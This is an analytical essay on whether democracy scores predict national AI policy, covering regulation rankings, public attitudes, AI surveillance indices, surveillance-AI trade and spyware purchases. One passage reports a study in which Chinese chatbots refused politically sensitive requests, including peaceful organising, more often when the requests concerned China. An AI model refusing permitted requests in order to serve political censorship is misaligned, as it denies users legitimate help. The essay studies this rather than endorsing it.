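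Some of the metrics cover basic facts about a law, such as whether the legislature has adopted it, whether it is new or adapts older law, and whether it applies to companies, government agencies or individuals. Others cover who enforces the law, whether it requires outside audits, and whether violators face fines, injunctions or criminal charges. The taxonomy also separates *ex ante* rules, which developers must satisfy before release, from *ex post* rules, which provide remedies after harm. It makes another distinction between rules about a technology, such as generative AI, and rules about a use, such as social scoring.

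The paper applies these metrics to five early frameworks, from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil, and the results do not divide neatly by political system. China and the EU rank highest for the maturity of their digital law, followed by Canada and Brazil, then the United States. China and the EU both rely on *ex ante* checks, while the United States leans towards remedies after the fact. China and the United States focus on types of technology, whereas the EU, Canada and Brazil began with how the technology is used.

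Comparing specific measures is more informative than comparing totals of laws. For example, a forecaster could test whether democracy scores predict the use of independent audits, which may depend on how far a government tolerates outside scrutiny. But none of the eleven metrics records a law's purpose. China's rules require security assessments before release and also serve to control online information, so a system that records only legal mechanisms would group censorship with consumer protection.

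Five frameworks are also too few for a statistical test. The paper covers only frameworks with enforceable duties and influence abroad, so it cannot show why other states do not regulate. President Trump revoked one of the five, the US executive order, in January 2025, and another, Canada's bill, failed in Parliament. Any wider use of the taxonomy would need to include states without rules and record when rules end.

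### Rankings that already contain democracy

Researchers might instead use a ready-made ranking of national AI policy. One of the best known is *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy organisation. It rated 80 countries on twelve metrics, with Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom at the top. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) describes the ranking's focus as fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law. A democracy score will predict such a ranking partly because the two measure some of the same things.

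The overlap is sometimes direct. One metric in CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) is whether a country implements the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and its score "now tracks the designation of Freedom House" as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. A researcher who tested Freedom in the World against that edition would partly be comparing Freedom House's ratings with themselves. Freedom House also derives its own method from the Universal Declaration, so the two would overlap even if CAIDP did its own scoring.

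*Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance* (Rotenberg, 2026) lists the 2026 metrics, which still include public participation in AI policy, as well as endorsing and implementing the declaration. Rotenberg, who directs CAIDP, adds that countries that exclude civil society cannot reach the top tier. This rule makes it nearly impossible for a closed autocracy to rank highly, whatever its safety rules require.

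A simplified calculation shows how much a little overlap can matter. Suppose a ranking adds up twelve equally weighted metrics with the same spread, that *k* of them copy a democracy score, and that the others are unrelated to democracy and to one another. The ranking's correlation with the democracy score is then

*k* / √(*k*² + 12 − *k*)

The correlation is 0.29 with one copied metric, 0.53 with two, and 0.71 with three, but these figures would not be evidence about AI policy.

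Some changes in the ranking are not circular. The United States fell to the third of five tiers in 2026, but Freedom House still rated it Free, so a metric that followed the rating would not have changed. Rotenberg attributes the drop to changes in AI policy, such as the withdrawal from international commitments and the repeal of Biden's executive order. *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford, 2026) suggests that state laws may have kept the country from falling further.

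Circularity can also make rival predictors, such as income, look stronger than they are. The *AGILE Index 2025*, which ranks AI governance in 40 countries, includes a country's level of AI development in the score. Richer countries tend to have more developed AI industries, so income would probably predict this ranking well. A researcher can avoid the problem by dropping any metric that overlaps with the predictor and testing the rest separately, for instance whether a country has an independent AI regulator.

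### One decision that looks like 27

Statistical tests usually treat each country as a separate piece of evidence. The EU breaks this assumption because one law binds all 27 members. In an invented example, 40 of 100 states are democracies, and 27 of those 40 belong to the EU.

| Group | States | States with a binding AI law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies in the EU | 27 | 27 | 100% |
| Other democracies | 13 | 3 | 23% |
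| Non-democracies | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Of the 40 democracies, 30 (75 per cent) have a law, compared with 20 per cent of the non-democracies. This gap of 55 percentage points would be highly statistically significant on a standard test. Outside the EU, the gap is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. The overall gap comes almost entirely from one piece of EU legislation, which is counted 27 times, once for each member state.

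Forecasts for the same 100 states show a similar pattern. Guessing from EU membership alone is right 85 times, and adding the democracy score does not improve any guess. The score seems to help a great deal if EU membership is left out, since guessing that no state has a law is right 58 times and guessing that only democracies have one is right 78 times. An out-of-sample test would miss this problem if the researcher held back countries at random, because the model could learn about the EU law from France and then "predict" Germany. The researcher would need to hold back the whole EU at once.

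Discarding the EU altogether would be too strict. The Union admits only democracies, and their elected governments negotiated the AI Act, so democracy may have influenced the Act through membership. Members can also go further on their own, as Italy did with its national law in 2025. Still, the Act is much closer to one decision than to 27, so a study should report its results with and without the EU.

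Copying creates a weaker form of the same problem. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Brazil modelled its bill's risk categories on the EU's. If Brazil passes the bill, the law will be evidence about both Brazil's government and Europe's influence.

### Few frontier states, and rich democracies

Some policies can be compared across very few states. Only the United States and China have a large frontier AI industry to govern, and they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of democracy.

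Widening the group to the seven countries that Microsoft found to have an AI model in the top 200 does not solve this, because six are democracies and China is the only autocracy. If a researcher holds China back to test the statistical model, the remaining data contain no autocracies to learn from. If China stays in, any estimate of how autocracies behave is based on China alone.

Studies of surveillance or general AI laws can cover far more countries, but democracies tend to be rich, which makes it hard to separate democracy's contribution from income's. In a regression on those two predictors alone, the standard error of the estimate for democracy is 1/√(1 − *r*²) times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, where *r* is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.8 would make it about 1.7 times as large.

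Rich autocracies such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and poorer democracies such as Ghana, help most to separate the effect of democracy from that of income, because they break the usual link between democracy and wealth. Few states fit either description, and several of the rich autocracies are also unusual in depending on oil and having small populations. A result that changes when a researcher removes two or three Gulf monarchies from the sample is weak evidence about autocracies in general.

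Forecasters can partly avoid this difficulty because they do not have to decide whether wealth or democracy causes the policy. They can compare out-of-sample forecasts based on income, on the democracy score and on both. If the forecasts using both are no more accurate than those using income alone, the democracy score has not helped, even if it correlates strongly with the policy.

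## Why democracy might shape AI policy, and why it might not

Few studies have directly tested the link between democracy and AI policy. *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared the EDI with four categories of national AI policy, but its sample was too small to support a conclusion. With so little evidence, the theoretical reasons to expect a link matter more. Democracy could affect policy through voters, courts and legislatures, the press, or what rulers must do to stay in power. These causes do not all push policy in the same direction, and on a rival account none of them matters much.

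### Voters

The argument from voters has three premises: citizens of democracies are warier of AI, wary citizens want more rules, and elected governments give voters what they want.

There is fairly good evidence that people in more democratic countries are warier of AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compared 47 countries' scores on the 2024 EIU Democracy Index with their average answers to an online survey, which 48,340 adults completed between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, people in more democratic countries were less accepting of the use of AI, considered it less trustworthy, and were less willing to rely on it.

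The table shows the change in each attitude, in standard deviations, when a country's democracy score is one standard deviation higher. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely countries differ.

| Attitude | Democracy score alone | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | −0.70 | −0.24 |
| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.77 | −0.30 |
| Trust | −0.69 | −0.17 (not significant) |

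The link between democracy scores and lower trust in AI shrinks by roughly three-fifths to three-quarters with controls for income per person, age, sex, education, and people's knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and training in it. With all these controls, people in a country five points higher on the EIU's ten-point scale rate AI about a third of a point less trustworthy on a seven-point scale.

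Controlling for AI training could hide part of a real difference, because people who like AI may be more likely to seek training in it. The full model fits eleven predictors to only 47 countries, so overfitting is a serious risk. Still, the link appears with Freedom House and V-Dem scores, and with EIU scores from 2017, before the AI boom. It becomes somewhat stronger without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so a few autocracies that are enthusiastic about AI do not account for it.

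The premise that wary citizens want more rules has weaker support. Kiss and Rosa-García used the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which found almost the same level of concern about AI's harms in advanced economies (79 per cent) as in emerging ones (78 per cent). People in emerging economies were more enthusiastic mainly because they expected more benefits. Majorities wanted AI regulation in every country surveyed except India, where 48 per cent did.

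Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. On a seven-point scale, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China (5.59) and lowest in India (4.77), the only two autocracies in the sample by V-Dem's classification. The five democracies ranged from 5.07 in South Africa to 5.54 in the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to regulatory proposals of every kind, so their higher agreement may be partly due to how they use rating scales.

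The respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied at random in purpose, who wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals to protect people's safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. This preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China. In China, it could have been due to chance. Democracy may therefore affect what people want from AI rules more than whether they want any, but seven countries are too few to be sure.

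The weakest premise is that governments do what voters want. In June 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*. Yet federal policy moved towards lighter regulation in 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

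Democracy may have little effect on AI policy partly because few voters follow the subject. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 83 per cent of people knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. Awareness was highest in China, at 49 per cent. Party loyalty also affects people's judgement. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that in most of the 25 countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI well. A government may therefore lose few votes by regulating AI badly.

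*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls the belief that democracy can hold AI to account a "democracy fallacy". That is too sweeping, because elected bodies, especially local ones, do sometimes respond. In early November 2026, Crow's Nest's surveillance newsletter *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026) reported that at least ten American local governments had moved to drop or curb licence-plate cameras made by Flock.

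### Courts and legislatures

Democracies usually have courts and legislatures that can overrule the executive, so they should be better able to stop abusive surveillance. In autumn 2026 a US federal judge threw out evidence because a deputy had searched Flock's records without a warrant (Constantin, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, 2026). In November another federal judge ruled that police may not arrest someone because of an uncorroborated AI match. Prosecutors had dropped their case against the plaintiff after he showed that he was not at the bank when the alleged fraud took place (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

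Other courts have sided with the authorities. A California court dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches of San Jose's licence-plate data (Nishar and Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*). In April 2026 the High Court in London upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. Local Government Lawyer reports that the judges rejected the claim that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the technology. By November the force was testing phone-based face recognition with 100 officers.

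Courts also tend to act only after police have started using a system and someone has brought a case, so they are more likely to limit surveillance than to prevent it. Some systems escape review altogether. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China and found that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often face no formal oversight.

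The need for legislative approval can also delay or block safety rules. The EU took three years to pass the AI Act, and Canada's bill failed. China has regulated each generation of AI as it arrived, using administrative provisions that need no legislative vote, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after chatbots came into wide use.

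This speed depends on the type of rule as well as the type of regime. China's leaders have planned a comprehensive AI law since 2023 and have still not enacted it. American presidents can also act quickly through executive orders, but their successors can revoke those orders just as quickly. Legislative checks may therefore lead democracies to adopt fewer rules at first but keep them longer.

### The press

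Journalists can expose misuse of surveillance, and embarrassed officials may then restrict it. The University at Buffalo, for example, paused its trial of Flock cameras after some of its police employees were suspended. Countries with high press-freedom scores should therefore have fewer lasting abuses.

Press freedom also affects the data. Crow's Nest's newsletter of 24 November, *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), listed 22 stories, mostly from the United States and Britain, including cases of officers misusing licence-plate databases in three police departments. The newsletter is in English, which explains some of the imbalance, but reporters in a closed autocracy could not safely publish many stories like these.

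Suppose two governments each run 50 face-recognition systems. If reporters and public records reveal 40 of them in the free country and 15 in the other, a dataset built from open sources will show more than twice as many in the free country. A researcher could then conclude that democracies use more AI surveillance when they use the same amount or less. The bias depends on the source, because some autocracies publish useful records. China's finance ministry, for instance, publishes government purchasing contracts, including police orders for face recognition.

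### Rulers' survival

Autocrats have little to fear from elections, but an uprising can overthrow them. People are more willing to join a protest if they expect many others to join, so autocrats want to find out who is discontented and keep those people from organising. This gives autocrats a motive to watch their citizens with AI and to control what chatbots tell them.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested the surveillance half of this argument using those Chinese contracts. After local unrest, police bought more face-recognition AI in the following quarter. To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers looked at weather that makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places where police had already bought more AI. AI purchases by other government agencies made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible.

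Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their study covers only China, so it cannot show that democracies behave differently. An elected government might also buy cameras after riots.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that autocrats gain less from AI surveillance than many people think, because real dissidents are rare. Suppose a system is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a threat to the regime. Among a million people, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about one flagged person in a hundred would be a threat. Arresting everyone flagged would anger the public, while a stricter threshold would miss more of the real threats.

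This objection is about how well surveillance works, but rulers may buy surveillance systems even if the objection is correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that surveillance helps police identify people they already suspect, and that citizens censor themselves when they think someone may be watching.

The same fear of protest should make autocrats regulate chatbots strictly. China's 2023 rules, for example, require content consistent with "core socialist values". *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in their political details. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. They also refused to help organise collective action more often than they refused to express opinions, even when the action was peaceful and supported the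 government. This fits the theory that rulers fear organisation more than criticism, though the experiments cannot show whether regulation or something else in the models' development caused the refusals.

A state can control content strictly without adopting strict safety rules. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), China kept the content rules in its 2023 measures but dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing when it wanted to support its AI industry. The survival argument therefore gives autocracies a reason to adopt binding rules only if those rules protect the regime.

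### Wealth, rivalry and industry

The rival explanation is that democracy scores correlate with AI policy because democracies tend to be rich and to share the same allies. Rich states can afford both surveillance systems and regulators. Pew Research Center also found that people in richer countries have heard more about AI. In Kiss and Rosa-García's data, controlling for income, education, age and sex halves the link between democracy and acceptance of AI, even without controlling for knowledge of AI.

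Security rivalry discourages safety rules because each power fears that the rules would slow it down more than its competitor. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that this makes the United States and China wary of binding limits. Governments with large AI companies also have more to lose from strict rules than those that import the technology. These motives could explain why GIGA puts the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel in the same business-friendly group as China and the Gulf monarchies. Similar motives may shape trade. In *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Unver and Ertan found that military spending and income per person were two of the strongest influences on American AI exports, although regime type also mattered.

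It is easy to find an economic interest that explains a policy after the fact, which weakens this account. France has a leading AI developer but is subject to the AI Act, and China has a large AI industry but still imposes content rules on it. A fair test would have to measure wealth, rivalry, the size of the AI industry and democracy before the policy decisions.

### What each account predicts

Openness is the hardest policy choice to make predictions about. Voters wary of AI might want to restrict open weights but also want the government to disclose its own use of AI. Courts can order disclosure and protect publication as free speech. An autocrat has reason to hide official uses of AI and block foreign chatbots, but may tolerate open weights from domestic companies. Liu and colleagues found the gap in refusals about China even among open-weight models, so some political restrictions may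 persist wherever the weights are used.

The accounts based on domestic politics offer no strong reason for democracies to aim export controls at autocracies. Voters may dislike sales to dictators, but few are likely to choose a government for that reason, and the executive often decides alone, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026. Rivalry would lead the US to control exports to China, its main competitor, but because China is also an autocracy, those controls would look like an effect of regime type.

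| Account | Surveillance deployment | Binding safety rules | Openness | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Less in democracies | More in democracies | More official disclosure; unclear for open weights | Weak pressure against sales to dictators |
| Courts and legislatures | More legal limits in democracies | Slower in democracies, but longer lasting | More disclosure; harder to ban open weights | Little effect if the executive decides alone |
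| Press | Fewer lasting abuses in free countries, but more on record | More after scandals | More official disclosure | Little effect |
| Rulers' survival | More in autocracies | Strict on content in autocracies, not necessarily on other risks | Autocracies hide official uses and block foreign services | No clear prediction |
| Wealth, rivalry and industry | More in rich states and those facing rivals | Fewer in states with large AI industries or strong rivals | Depends on whether open weights help domestic companies | Aimed at rivals, whatever their regime |

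## Surveillance deployment

The theories differ most sharply on surveillance, and researchers' tests of them give different results depending on the outcome measured. Democracy scores might do little to predict whether a government has AI surveillance tools, somewhat more to predict which country's companies supplied them, and more still to predict whether officials use them against critics.

### The 2019 count of users

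The first test is the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Its creator, Feldstein (2019), checked in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* whether public evidence showed that the government of each of 176 countries used AI for surveillance. The index covers facial recognition, safe-city platforms and smart policing. Safe-city platforms link large numbers of cameras and sensors to a command centre. Smart policing feeds arrest records, social media posts and other data into software that forecasts crimes or picks out suspects.

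Feldstein worked with one full-time researcher and some volunteers to search news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources, most of them from 2017 to 2019. They accepted weaker web sources only when other sources confirmed them. They found at least one kind of AI surveillance tool in 75 countries, or 43 per cent of those covered. Facial recognition was the most common kind, found in 64 countries.

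To compare political systems, Feldstein averaged three democracy scores for 2018, from Freedom in the World, the EIU Democracy Index and the EDI, giving each equal weight. According to Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, an average of 8 or more out of 10 made a country a liberal democracy, 5 to 7.9 an electoral democracy, 2.5 to 4.9 an electoral autocracy, and anything lower a closed autocracy. Feldstein used V-Dem's labels but not its rules about elections, so Morocco, Singapore and Hong Kong counted as electoral democracies.

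Feldstein published the rate for each class and a list of the users. The class sizes below follow from those two.

| Class | Countries | With AI surveillance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracies | 39 | 20 | 51% |
| Electoral democracies | 61 | 25 | 41% |
| Electoral autocracies | 49 | 20 | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 27 | 10 | 37% |
| All | 176 | 75 | 43% |

Guessing that no country had deployed AI surveillance would be right for 101 of 176 countries. The best guesses based on regime class, "yes" for liberal democracies and "no" for the rest, would be right for 102. Knowing the class improves probability forecasts just as little. Giving every country a 43 per cent chance produces a Brier score of 0.245, and giving each country the rate for its class produces 0.242, an error about 1 per cent lower. Even this small improvement is overstated, because the rates were calculated from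 the same countries used to test them. If regime type made no difference, differences between classes this large would still occur by chance about two times in three.

Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries adopt AI surveillance, and suggested military spending as a better one. The data support the first claim for the outcome he measured. Contrary to the common expectation, the most democratic countries had the highest adoption rate.

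### What a yes or no leaves out

A country scores "yes" on the index whether it has one trial or a national system. In Xinjiang, Chinese police combine data from cameras, checkpoints, phones, and health and banking records, and detain people whom the software flags. In 2017 Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system with upgraded cameras and a command centre. Both systems count as evidence for a "yes". Feldstein chose yes-or-no scoring because he thought too little was known about how governments use the tools to score how heavily they use them without adding his own bias. For the same reason, the index does not separate lawful surveillance from abuse.

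The evidence is also incomplete, and the gaps are probably not random. Huawei has a reason to advertise its sales, while other companies don't publicise theirs. Feldstein left out eight countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, because the evidence was suggestive but not firm enough. Four more confirmed users among the 27 closed autocracies would raise their rate from 37 to 52 per cent, level with the liberal democracies. The index is therefore weak evidence on whether democracies or autocracies use more AI surveillance.

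Better purchase records would not entirely solve this. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) note in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that procurement disclosures can be late and selective, and capture formal adoption better than daily use. They looked instead for traces of AI-assisted writing in public government documents. Almost none appeared in 2021, but by 2026 four of their ten sources showed statistically significant signs of it. This approach would be much harder to apply to surveillance, because police do not publish their face searches.

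The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) added social media monitoring as a category and found AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries, 78 of which had facial recognition. The total was 22 higher than in 2019, but some of that increase reflects the added category and fuller reporting rather than new adoption.

Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, switched to V-Dem's own regime types, for 2021, and reports that 52 of the 97 countries using AI surveillance were democracies. V-Dem counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies that year, so about 58 per cent of democracies and 50 per cent of autocracies used it. The best single guess for every country was now "yes" rather than "no", and it was right for 97 of the 179. Guessing "yes" only for democracies was also right for 97 countries (52 democracies and 45 autocracies), so knowing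 the regime type did not improve the prediction.

A different grouping did show a gap. Feldstein identified 67 "swing states", meaning weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. He found the tools in 44 of them (66 per cent), compared with 47 per cent of other countries. AI surveillance may be most common in the middle of the democracy scale, a pattern that a simple correlation would miss. But Feldstein chose the group partly by judgement, and 55 of its members belong to China's Belt and Road Initiative, an infrastructure programme through which Chinese companies find many of their customers. His data also end in early 2022, before chatbots came into wide use, so they don't cover governments' use of frontier AI for surveillance.

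### Who buys more than expected

The most detailed study of purchases is *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025 version), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who linked unrest to police buying in China. They confirmed 313 international deals in the 1,300 sources behind the AIGS Index, then searched for deals by every company in the index and by 2,878 surveillance AI firms in a financial database. The result was 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

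The study divides buyers by Polity score. It counts countries that score 7 or more as mature democracies and groups all others together as weak democracies and autocracies. A flawed democracy with a score of 6 is therefore in the same group as Saudi Arabia, and the study cannot distinguish between them.

The paper's main finding is that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but its raw counts for the 100 largest economies show the opposite.

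| Average number of import deals | 48 mature democracies | 52 weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From other countries | 14.2 | 5.5 |

Mature democracies have more deals mainly because they are bigger and richer markets. The typical mature democracy in the sample has an economy about three times as large as the typical country in the other group. Most of the gap in deals comes from exporters other than China and the United States, such as Germany, whose companies sell security systems to other wealthy countries. A few very heavy buyers also raise the democracies' average.

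Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weak democracies and autocracies import more surveillance AI than their other technology imports would suggest. For comparison, they used UN customs data on other frontier technologies, such as robots and genomic products. For each pair of countries and each technology, they recorded whether one country sold it to the other, and estimated how the chance of a sale changed with the buyer's regime. The model controlled for the size of both economies and the distance between the two countries.

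Weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import one of the other technologies from a given country. The estimate for surveillance AI was 3.3 points higher, which leaves a gap of 0.5 points, so these states were about as likely to import it as mature democracies with economies of similar size.

This suggests that these governments want surveillance AI more than other advanced technology, but it does little to help forecast which countries will buy it. On that point the study agrees with Feldstein. The comparison also combines customs records, which cover nearly all trade in robots, with AI data that depend on companies and journalists announcing deals. Beraja and colleagues reduced this problem by analysing whether any sale took place rather than how many.

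The results are more useful for predicting who buys from China. Compared with their sales of other technologies, Chinese companies were 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. China's other exports showed almost no political tilt, so nearly all of that gap comes from its surveillance AI sales. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points, and the result falls short of the usual significance threshold once the model also controls for legal systems and religion. American exports showed no political tilt. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google, had restricted some surveillance AI sales, but the pattern for China was similar, though weaker, in deals made before the first of those policies appeared in 2018.

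### A study that finds the reverse

Ünver and Ertan's *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about suppliers. Using datasets from Stanford, Carnegie and the World Bank, and a model for outcomes with several categories, it found that American AI exports followed the buyer's regime type and Chinese ones did not. China sold to a wider range of countries, rich and poor, democratic and autocratic, while the United States sold to a smaller group of wealthy ones. The paper also found that more countries bought surveillance and policing products from the United States than from China. In 2019, Feldstein counted Chinese technology in 63 countries and American technology in 32, so the result must depend heavily on which products count as surveillance.

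Both teams used Carnegie's data, and Beraja and colleagues got similar results from Feldstein's sources alone, so the extra deals they collected are unlikely to explain the disagreement. The breadth of the data may explain some of it. Ünver and Ertan looked at AI and high technology in general, while Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced products. A buyer might get its office software from America and its street cameras from China, and a study that pools the two would not detect the difference.

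Income is a likelier source of the conflict. The main models of Beraja and colleagues control for the total size of each economy but not for income per person, which can be low even in a huge economy such as India's. Poorer countries have reasons unrelated to politics to choose Chinese suppliers. Feldstein noted that Chinese sales pitches often come with cheap loans, which matter most in places such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda. Because weak democracies and autocracies tend to be poorer, leaving out income per person could make a preference for low prices look like an effect of regime type.

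Comparing AI with other technologies removes the effect of income only if income affects all of them equally. Beraja and colleagues tested 167 other characteristics of importing countries and found that few were as closely linked to Chinese AI imports as political institutions. But they tested each one separately, so no model included both regime type and income. They did include Chinese aid and regime type in one model, and aid made no difference.

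Ünver and Ertan's own results favour the income explanation. In a later article, *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2024), they found that Chinese exports clustered in countries with lower income per person and American exports in wealthier ones.

The disagreement over purchases from the United States is harder to explain. Mature democracies made three times as many of these purchases as other states did. Estimates of how much of that gap is due to democracy depend on how well a study accounts for wealth, and the two studies accounted for it differently. A model with regime type, total output and income per person, fitted to earlier deals and tested on later ones, would show whether regime type or wealth forecasts better. Until that is done, knowing that a country is poor gives a forecaster at least as good a reason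 to expect a Chinese supplier as knowing that it is autocratic.

### Unrest and the timing of purchases

Beraja and colleagues also found that weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. They compared each country with itself from year to year and allowed for worldwide trends. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance that a country imported the technology that year was 7 percentage points higher, or almost 10 points higher with controls for trade, GDP and each country's own trend. That is a large change, since the average country in this group made about one such purchase every six years.

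Several checks support a political motive. Imports of Chinese AI did not rise in the years before unrest. In years of unrest, mature democracies did not buy more Chinese AI, and the other countries bought more Chinese weapons but not more American AI or more of the other Chinese technologies. The pattern fits the theory that rulers buy surveillance to stay in power, and it is not confined to China.

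The statistical evidence is not strong, however. The 7-point estimate misses the usual significance threshold, and the larger estimates barely reach it. The measure of unrest is also loose, because it comes from an automated count of about 18 million events in news reports that includes threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. A country that gets more press coverage in a given year could appear to have more unrest and also have more of its AI deals reported, although this would not explain why only Chinese deals increased.

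Purchases rose in the same year as the unrest and not in the following one, so last year's protests would not help predict this year's purchases. A forecaster would have to predict the unrest first. A democracy score could still help by identifying the countries where unrest is likely to lead to a purchase.

### Spyware purchases

*Spyware* is software that gives its operator secret remote access to a phone or computer. It does not have to use AI, but governments buy it for many of the same purposes as AI surveillance tools. Investigators can sometimes find traces of it on victims' devices, which makes misuse easier to prove than with street cameras.

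Regime type predicts spyware purchases somewhat better than it predicts AI surveillance. Feldstein and Kot (2023), in *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, found that 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from seized phones between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies, and Feldstein and Kot concluded that autocracies are much more likely to buy. There are about 90 countries of each type, so roughly 49 per cent of autocracies and 34 per cent of democracies bought these tools.

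The gap is just statistically significant by the usual test, but it would hardly improve a forecast. Guessing that no government had bought the tools would be right for about 105 of 179 countries. Guessing "yes" for autocracies would not do better, since slightly fewer than half of them bought the tools. Using the two rates as probabilities would lower the Brier score by only 2 or 3 per cent. Ward and his colleagues likewise found that statistically significant variables did little to improve forecasts of civil war.

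The inventory covers only commercial purchases, so it misses tools that the American, Israeli, Chinese and Russian intelligence services build for themselves. It also counts each country once, so one purchase by a small state would count as much as all the purchases by the more than 2,000 American police and other law enforcement agencies that have bought tools to extract data from phones. Some of the evidence, however, does not depend on a free press in the buyer's country. When hackers stole 400 gigabytes of files from the Italian company Hacking Team in 2015, they exposed invoices to customers regardless of their political systems.

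Newer counts are higher but not directly comparable. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast in October 2025 said that at least 80 of 195 countries were known to have bought commercial spyware, using a definition that excludes extracting data from seized phones. Such figures are minimums. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes how intermediaries between makers and buyers still make sales hard for researchers to trace.

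The suppliers are largely based in democracies. Of the 74 governments in Feldstein and Kot's inventory, 56 had bought from companies based in Israel or connected to it. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025) maps 561 companies, investors and other participants in the spyware market across 46 countries, and identifies 20 new American investors. Paragon, one of the best-known spyware makers, now belongs to a Florida private equity firm, which has merged it with a cyber defence company. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the two businesses earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 per cent, and planned to list on the Nasdaq. Ownership in a democracy evidently does not keep spyware off the market, though how democracies control its sale is a question for export policy.

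### Using the tools for repression

Democracy scores should be most useful for predicting whether governments abuse surveillance. Feldstein argued in 2019 that autocratic and semi-autocratic governments are more prone to this abuse than liberal democracies, and that the quality of a country's governance is the most important factor. He wrote in a 2022 essay that in his earlier research, limits on political liberties were strongly related to later abuse of surveillance technology.

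His indices cannot test this claim, because they do not record abuse. A test would also need democracy scores from before the abuse, since repression itself lowers a country's score.

Documented spyware cases show that elected governments also misuse surveillance. In Greece, according to Feldstein and Kot, government operators used Predator spyware against the phones of journalist Thanasis Koukakis and opposition leader Nikos Androulakis. They conclude that democracies and autocracies alike routinely spy on political rivals, journalists and critics. In Poland, prosecutors had charged nine people by early December 2026 over the use of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports that Tusk also accused the company of having access to the data, though NSO has long denied any operational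 role.

Democracies are supposed to correct abuses through measures like the Polish charges, but such charges are unusual. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) describes European victims who face years of legal battles and get few answers, because governments invoke national security. A high democracy score may therefore be a better predictor that abuse will eventually come to light than that it will not happen.

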